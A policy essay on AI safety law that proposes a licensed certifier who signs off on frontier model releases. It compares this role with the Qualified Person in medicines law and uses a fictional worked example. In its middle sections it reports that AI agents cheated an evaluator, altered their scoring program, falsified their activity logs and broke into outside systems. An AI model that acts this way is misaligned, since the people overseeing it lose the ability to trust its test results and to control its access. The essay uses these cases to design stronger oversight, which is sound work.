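A company that breaks its best-known safety rules may not breach SB 53. Anthropic says in a footnote to its policy that it handles the law's requirements in separate documents. If its chief executive released a model over the Responsible Scaling Officer's objection, that would break the policy but not necessarily the law. But SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that kept advertising a rule it had stopped following could breach the law that way.

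OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its published framework under SB 53 and summarises its approach under the EU's code of practice. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for the Californian duties and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the European ones. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment, so the attorney general might argue that those rules are also part of the SB 53 framework.

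New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The developer pays any fines, and no individual has to certify a release.

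Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An annual audit may take place months after a release, so it is more like a factory inspection than the certification of a batch. The law seems to place its duties on the company and let the company decide when to release a model, without requiring any individual to certify the release.

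### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has the largest fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

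Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining that judgement, normally by the time of release, but can release the model without waiting for an answer.

Signatories to the code also commit to defining clearly who in the company oversees systemic risk, who manages it and who checks that the controls work, and to giving those people enough authority and resources. A company could create a post much like the QP's under this commitment, but it could also spread the work across a board and several managers. Neither the Act nor the code requires any of these people to certify a release, and the provider pays any fines for these models.

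An executive who knowingly gave false test results to a federal agency or to investors could still face prosecution under the general criminal law. But the American doctrine under which John Park, the supermarket executive, was convicted would not apply to a breach of SB 53, because the doctrine concerns crimes and SB 53 imposes civil penalties.

These laws may focus on company documents because companies wrote the documents before the laws existed, whereas with QPs the legal duty came first. GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act.

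### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know the standards they are supposed to apply.

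The accord is voluntary, so it creates no new offence for a company or an executive. An auditor's unfavourable report could still embarrass a company or alarm its investors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outsiders examine their work from the inside. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access similar to employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

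OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for shorter, more specific projects, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have different tasks:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has six people at OpenAI for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
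- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

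Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. The attestation confirms a particular fact for a report and does not certify that a model is fit for release.

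The access is also narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's plan for evaluators with employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord.

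At both companies, the evaluators investigate and publish their findings, but management decides whether to release the model. The evaluators can make a reckless release harder to hide, but a report published after four months cannot prevent the release of a model that went on sale in the second month.

### Proposals for personal responsibility

The closest proposal to a QP's certificate was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that nearly became law in California. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release, and every year after that. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the statement and describe in it how they had checked compliance, including the materials they had reviewed.

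An earlier draft would have punished false statements as perjury. Critics complained that the bill could send developers to prison, and in August 2024 Wiener replaced that provision with civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, mainly because it selected models by their size and cost rather than their use. Even if he had signed it, the officer could have submitted the statement after the public had started using the model.

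Canada's government went further on punishment in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which it proposed in June 2022. The bill would have made it a crime to make an AI system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm then occurred. An individual could have received up to five years in prison, less a day. The bill would not have required anyone to certify that a release was safe. It lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

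Some legal scholars would regulate the engineers instead. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), Chinmayi Sharma proposes that people who build commercial AI products should need a licence, follow technical standards set by their profession and face malpractice claims. She argues this would move control over design decisions from companies to engineers, who could then refuse unsafe work as professionals. Bryan Choi is more doubtful in *AI Malpractice* (2024). Courts let some professions, such as medicine, set their own standard of care partly because society cannot do without them, and he does not think AI development is that essential yet.

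None of these proposals uses the QP as its model, and no other prominent proposal seems to. Writers on AI who borrow from medicines law usually draw on how it approves products. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on the FDA's system to argue that developers should have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe. This would give AI something like a marketing authorisation, but would leave open who checks each later version.

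## Could a named person certify AI model releases

Parts of the QP's role already appear in American proposals for AI, but nobody seems to have combined them. In 2025 Anthropic suggested that the law should require each developer to name a corporate officer responsible for its safety framework and to confirm, before deploying a frontier model, that it had put the framework into practice. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire a licensed verification organisation, whose lead assessor would sign a certificate with each report.

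European medicines law goes further than either proposal. A QP signs personally for each batch, which stays in quarantine until then. Anthropic's confirmation would come from the company, and the assessor's reports could be six months apart. Whether a similar duty could work for AI depends first on what the person would be certifying.

### A product without a specification

The Irish QP could reject the tablets at 94.2 per cent because a regulator had already set the limit, but no regulator has set comparable limits for a frontier model.

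Medicine batches can differ, but copies of an AI model are identical files, so comparing them would achieve little. It is harder to judge whether the model's design is acceptable, which for medicines is the regulator's decision. An AI certifier would therefore have to do part of the regulator's job as well as the Qualified Person's.

Some of the QP's ordinary work would still apply to AI releases. Developers often adjust a model and its safeguards until shortly before release, so the released version may not be the one the testers examined. A certifier could check that the two versions match.

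The closest thing to a specification is the developer's own safety framework, which a certifier could check item by item, but the developer can relax that framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards that later revisions could not weaken.

ARI also separates compliance (whether the developer follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework meets the federal minimum). Accredited private bodies could eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy. The same division would suit a company's certifier, who could then check a release without having to decide how much danger the public should accept.

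A general legal standard would help the certifier much less. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which includes a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident. A QP doesn't have to weigh a medicine's benefits against possible deaths for each batch. California's SB 1047 first required "reasonable assurance" and later "reasonable care". According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), the change probably made the bill less rigorous but legally more certain, because courts have applied the reasonable care standard for centuries. In September 2026 senators were also discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm,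 according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such standards are better suited to a court judging after a disaster than to a certifier who has to decide before the launch.

Measured limits would be the closest match to a medicine's specification, but nobody knows how to set them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes considerable disagreement about how to identify and measure frontier risks. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity describes an ability in words, so staff have to judge whether a model has it. Testers may also miss a dangerous ability because they didn't try hard enough to draw it out.

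Recent incidents exposed worse problems with the tests. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts these events from a UN scientific panel's report. After OpenAI disclosed them, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually identified four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

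Four in 141,000 is about one in 35,000. If that were the true rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have a 97 per cent chance of finding no incidents, and testers would need about 106,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The real rate depends heavily on the task and on how well the test environment is sealed. A limit based on a few thousand runs could therefore control common failures but not rare ones.

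*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* replies that regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power also began without mature safety science, and that the standards created pressure to produce it. The QP's history only partly supports this. QPs existed before Europe's common GMP guidelines, but the first QPs already had an approved product to compare each batch with.

For now, a certifier could honestly state that the developer carried out the required tests, that the file reports the results accurately and that the release complies with a published framework. Certifying that the model is safe would go well beyond the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the lead assessor would certify only that the report is accurate and complete, that the assessing organisation was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the rules. The report would discuss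 whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, but the signature would not guarantee that the model is harmless.

### What would need a certificate

A batch of tablets has a clear beginning and end, but an AI product can change several times in a month. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes regulating the whole system that the developer provides, including the software around the model and the tools the model can use. This seems right because a model that can only answer questions may become much more dangerous once it can run programs. The FRONTIER Act would require a new transparency report for a "substantial modification", such as a new feature, a new way for customers to retrain the model, or publication of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works).

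The table suggests how a certification law could treat each kind of change. No legislature has proposed these rules.

| Event | What the certifier would examine | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Full tests of the final version, with its safeguards and tools | New certificate |
| Update | A record of the changes and repeat tests for dangerous abilities | New certificate if the update could add such an ability or weaken a safeguard |
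| Change in safeguards | Tests of the whole system with the new settings | Certificate before loosening them; notice after tightening them |
| Internal use | Containment, monitoring and early test results | Separate certificate before wide use inside the company |
| Open weights | Tests without safeguards and after hostile retraining | Separate certificate with stricter limits |

Developers should be free to tighten a safeguard immediately, because waiting for a signature would leave a known weakness open for longer.

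Internal use is harder to regulate because testing a model means using it. The law would have to allow tests in a sealed environment without a certificate, then require one before the model could write the company's code or reach the internet. Both ARI and the FRONTIER Act would cover internal use. At OpenAI, a certifier who saw the file only before the public release would have been months too late.

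A mistake is more serious when a model's weights are open. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, much faster than a drug company can collect tablets from pharmacies. But it can't recall weights that strangers have downloaded. Brookings noted in 2024 that someone could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so the certifier should assume that users will remove them.

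*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes who may release a dangerous capability from who may authorise a business to act on it. The certifier would decide only on release, so a release certificate would not settle whether a hospital or bank should use the model for a particular task.

### Evidence from people and from AI systems

Like a QP, an AI certifier would have to rely on other people's work. Useful evidence would include complete test logs, reports from outside evaluators and records of incidents during training. The certifier would also need to know what the company had withheld from the evaluators, since a favourable report means little if they had no access to the final model.

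Even honest records can leave out something important. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A certifier who signed in June might have had a truthful file with nothing alarming in it. The file should therefore include unexplained events as well as confirmed failures.

A model under test should not be able to edit the evidence about itself. During the OpenAI incident, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a separate monitoring system record what an agent does. A certifier could rely only on logs recorded this way.

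AI systems also grade tests and summarise results, and a certifier could not redo all that work by hand. An article in PharmTech (2026) points out that medicine makers have always depended on people, who are unreliable. They manage this by qualifying staff, monitoring their performance and giving important decisions to a named person. A developer could treat an AI grader similarly by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

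This comparison has a limit, because copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and a grader from the same family might miss the tested model's errors. The certifier should want a different system, or people, to check a random sample. Trinity College Dublin's *QP In The Loop*, slides for a talk to QPs, warns that human oversight of AI can be a "dangerous fantasy" when overload leads people to take shortcuts and miss obvious errors.

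ARI has a useful test for research automated by AI, which is whether a supervisor can still assess the output properly given its volume and speed. A certifier could apply the same test to the evidence file and refuse to certify the release if there is too much to assess in the time available, as there would be if a company delivered 40,000 pages on Monday for a launch on Wednesday.

### Finding a certifier who can refuse

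No degree covers everything a certifier would need to know, which includes machine learning, computer security, statistics and something about biological weapons. A long list of compulsory subjects would soon go out of date, as the QP's list did. An interview by experienced assessors, like the British one for QPs, would probably test judgement better, though at first there would be no experienced AI certifiers to conduct it.

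Licensing has met opposition in computing before. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) reports that Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, opposed licensing as "premature" and unlikely to make software more reliable. By contrast, *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023) proposes a fully regulated AI profession with legal duties, indemnity insurance and disciplinary hearings.

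Licensing only release certifiers would be a much smaller task. The Carnegie Endowment counted five to ten American frontier firms in 2025, so three certifiers at each would make 15 to 30 people. Most would have to come from the companies they would be checking, because few people elsewhere have worked with such models. They might own shares in the developer or hope to return to a research job there. The law could ban those shareholdings and impose a waiting period before certifiers took another post at the company, but it couldn't remove all their ties to the industry.

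AI certifiers would also need more protection than EU law gives QPs, because refusing a model could hold up a company's main product for the year, while a tablet maker whose batch is refused loses one batch. The rule that auditors cannot be dismissed over a difference of professional opinion would be a good starting point. The law should also require every refusal to be reported to the regulator, with reasons, which would make it harder for a company to quietly ask a second certifier.

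Existing company rules are a weak basis for a named certifier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's framework a score of 10 per cent for designating people to advise and challenge management on risk. The framework requires senior leaders to review the safeguards before they decide whether to release a model, but this review does not replace a person who can refuse a release that management wants.

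Britain's senior managers regime makes named executives accountable for particular parts of a financial firm. When regulators consulted on whether AI needed its own named responsibility, the feedback opposed one, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability*. This is a reason not to create a separate post for certifying AI releases. But the case for one is stronger at a frontier developer, because releasing models is its main business, whereas a bank uses AI in many departments that already have responsible managers.

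### Penalties for dishonesty, carelessness and error

A sensible law would match the penalty to what the certifier did wrong. Knowingly signing a false statement could be a crime. Signing without reading the file could lead to suspension or a fine, even if the model proves harmless. A competent certifier whose reasonable judgement turned out badly should face no penalty.

The dispute over SB 1047's perjury clause shows that the law should state explicitly that honest mistakes are not punishable. Critics warned about prison, but Brookings explained that a perjury conviction in California requires someone to have wilfully stated as true something they knew was false, so honest mistakes and wrong predictions would not have counted. Brookings also thought that dropping the clause might make little difference, because perjury convictions are rare.

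An executive who knowingly lies to investors or a federal agency can already face prosecution, so *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) overstates the gap when it says that developers report safety results without personal liability for misrepresenting them. But no named person seems to have a legal duty to make sure that the safety information is right before a release.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision instead of its outcome. Reviewers would ask whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics. This would protect a careful certifier from being blamed in hindsight for a bad outcome, and would let a regulator act against a careless one even if no harm followed.

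### A hypothetical release

*The law, company and figures in this example are fictional.*

Suppose a law prohibits large developers from releasing a new frontier model until a licensed certifier has signed off on it. The certifier works for the developer but may not own shares in it. The regulator has set one measured limit for cyberattacks. When expert testers try to get the model, with its safeguards on, to break into a practice network, no more than 1 per cent of attempts may succeed.

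A developer plans to launch its model on a Thursday. Two weeks earlier, the certifier receives an evidence file containing:

- a digital fingerprint of the model and its settings, which would change if anyone altered them;
- the results of every required test, including abandoned runs;
- activity logs that the model could not edit;
- outside evaluators' reports, with a list of anything the company withheld from them;
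- incidents and unexplained events from training and internal use;
- staff objections and the company's written answers.

The certificate is short:

> I certify that the version identified here is the version tested, that the developer has completed the tests required by law and by its published safety framework, and that the results meet the limits in force today. I have reviewed the evidence file and know of no unresolved finding that contradicts this statement. This certificate does not guarantee that the model is safe.

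This certificate also gives the certifier's name, licence number and signature, the date, and the permitted form of release. It would cover access through the company's own service but not publication of the weights.

On Tuesday evening, two days before the launch, an outside team reports that it broke into the practice network in 9 of 300 attempts, or 3 per cent. The company's testers repeat the exercise overnight and succeed once in 300 attempts. A manager proposes using the new result, which is below the limit.

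The certifier asks whether the outside team made a mistake, and nobody can find one. Combining the tests gives 10 successes in 600 attempts, or 1.7 per cent, which is still too high. If both teams were equally good, a split this uneven would have only about a 2 per cent chance of occurring. The outsiders were probably better at attacking the model, so their result is a better guide to what a skilled criminal could do. A medicines laboratory is not allowed to keep testing until a sample passes, and the same principle applies to testing the model.

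On Wednesday the certifier refuses in writing, stating the result and the limit and asking for a stronger safeguard and a new test by the same outside team. The regulator receives a copy that day, and the launch cannot go ahead. The company may hire another certifier, but that person must read the refusal and explain any different conclusion to the regulator.

The company appeals to a panel of three independent experts, arguing that the outside team had a tool no customer will get. The panel has ten working days to decide. If the company is right, the panel can order a new test without the tool, or authorise the release in its members' own names. It can't make the certifier sign, because a certificate signed under orders would not be evidence of the certifier's own judgement. If the tool made no difference, the refusal stands.

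A government might still need the model urgently, for example to find the flaw that criminals are using to shut down hospitals. A named minister may then permit a limited release, giving reasons that become public once the emergency is over. The permission lapses after 72 hours unless a court extends it. ARI proposes a similar time limit for emergency orders, though its orders would stop a dangerous model instead of releasing one.

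If the bad result had arrived on Friday, a day after the launch, the company would have had to tell the certifier and the regulator immediately. It could then have restricted the service while it investigated. If it had published the weights, it could have done little more than warn people.

### The arguments for a certifier

The best reason to create the role is the power to refuse, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. In the example, the company could not launch the model while its own staff and the outsiders were still arguing about the test.

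A named certifier would also make responsibility clearer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an identifiable person to be responsible for each important decision, because it can become unclear who is responsible when a committee decides. They compare the protection needed by someone who challenges a decision to Toyota's "andon cord", which any worker may pull to stop the production line without punishment. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea, but the argument doesn't depend on their products.

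Regulators would gain a dated record of the evidence, the objections and the decision. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy about testing and governance makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish liability after harm occurs. With the refusal on file, an investigator would not have to reconstruct the launch from old emails and the memories of people who may have left the company.

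All this assumes that the certifier will sometimes use the power. As with QPs, there is no direct evidence that a named signatory reduces harm.

### Objections and replies

The company could use the certifier as a scapegoat. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) favours licensing the developers of high-risk AI but warns against treating an organisation's failures as individual ones. A certifier does not choose the training budget or decide how many safety researchers to hire. Supporters can reply that the record would name the people who supplied evidence, raised objections and set the deadline, and that the company would remain liable. This reply works only if the law keeps the company liable.

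The certifier might also become too cautious. Approving a harmful release could end their career, while delaying a useful model by six months would harm few identifiable people. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Judging the certifier's decision instead of its outcome would help, as would a quick appeal, but some bias would remain because a refusal would usually still be easier to defend than a harmful release.

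False assurance is harder to deal with. Customers may see the word "certified" and assume that the model is safe, regardless of the small print. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a similar problem with their own proposals, and warn that the market may take published answers as a sign that somebody has dealt with the danger. A better name, such as "release compliance certificate", would help a little. But if the tests are too weak to justify much confidence, the certificate could still do more harm than good by discouraging further questions.

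A fine or prison sentence for one employee also could not compensate thousands of victims if a model caused harm on that scale. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, partly to encourage them to monitor each other. Personal penalties can still discourage false signatures and give an honest certifier a reason to cite when refusing an impatient manager, but other rules must provide the compensation.

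A refusal also binds only one company, so the public faces much the same risk if a competitor in another country releases a similar model the next day. This is a good argument for international rules, but it only weakly supports letting each company ignore its own test results.

### Three possible designs

Legislators could ask the chief executive to certify a model's release. Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese proposed a similar duty for aircraft makers' chief executives in *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. They based it on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for knowingly signing false ones. They cited a 2006 survey in which 68 per cent of auditors thought the requirement had improved financial reporting,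 but the survey did not measure fraud.

Blazer and Coglianese answered the objection that chief executives lack the expertise by pointing out that chief executives don't check every bookkeeping entry either, but choose capable people and oversee the controls. For AI, requiring the chief executive's signature would put pressure on the person who controls the budget, which the QP system doesn't do. But safety testers have no rules as detailed and settled as those for preparing accounts. A chief executive who wants to release a model is also unlikely to refuse to certify it.

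An outside certifier would be more independent of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, so that developers do not assess themselves and governments do not have to supply all the expertise. The auditors' independence depends largely on who chooses and pays them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose their verifier, because they could look for a lenient one. ARI proposes passing fees through a fund run by the regulator and limiting how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer.

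ARI sees no healthy market for such verifiers yet, so it would start with government examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry. The government would still need enough staff to keep up with every release.

Proposals also differ on legal protection for verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would generally protect a licensed verifier from claims over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. ARI would accept limited protection at first but remove it once the government depended on the verifiers' work. Other schemes would protect developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding participating companies from some claims over users' misuse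 of their models. Connecticut has created a pilot in which certification would help a company in court without giving it complete protection.

Combining an internal certifier with company liability would come closest to the QP system. The certifier would know the model and could stop a release at short notice, while the company would still have to pay for the harm it caused. Model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a company could not defend itself by claiming that its AI had acted on its own.

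This seems the best of the three designs, provided that outsiders run some of the tests and the chief executive must answer for the budget and the deadline. Company liability would be useful even without a certifier, but if legislators required a certifier before making companies liable, the public could be worse off, because a company could keep the profits from a risky release and blame the employee who signed for it.
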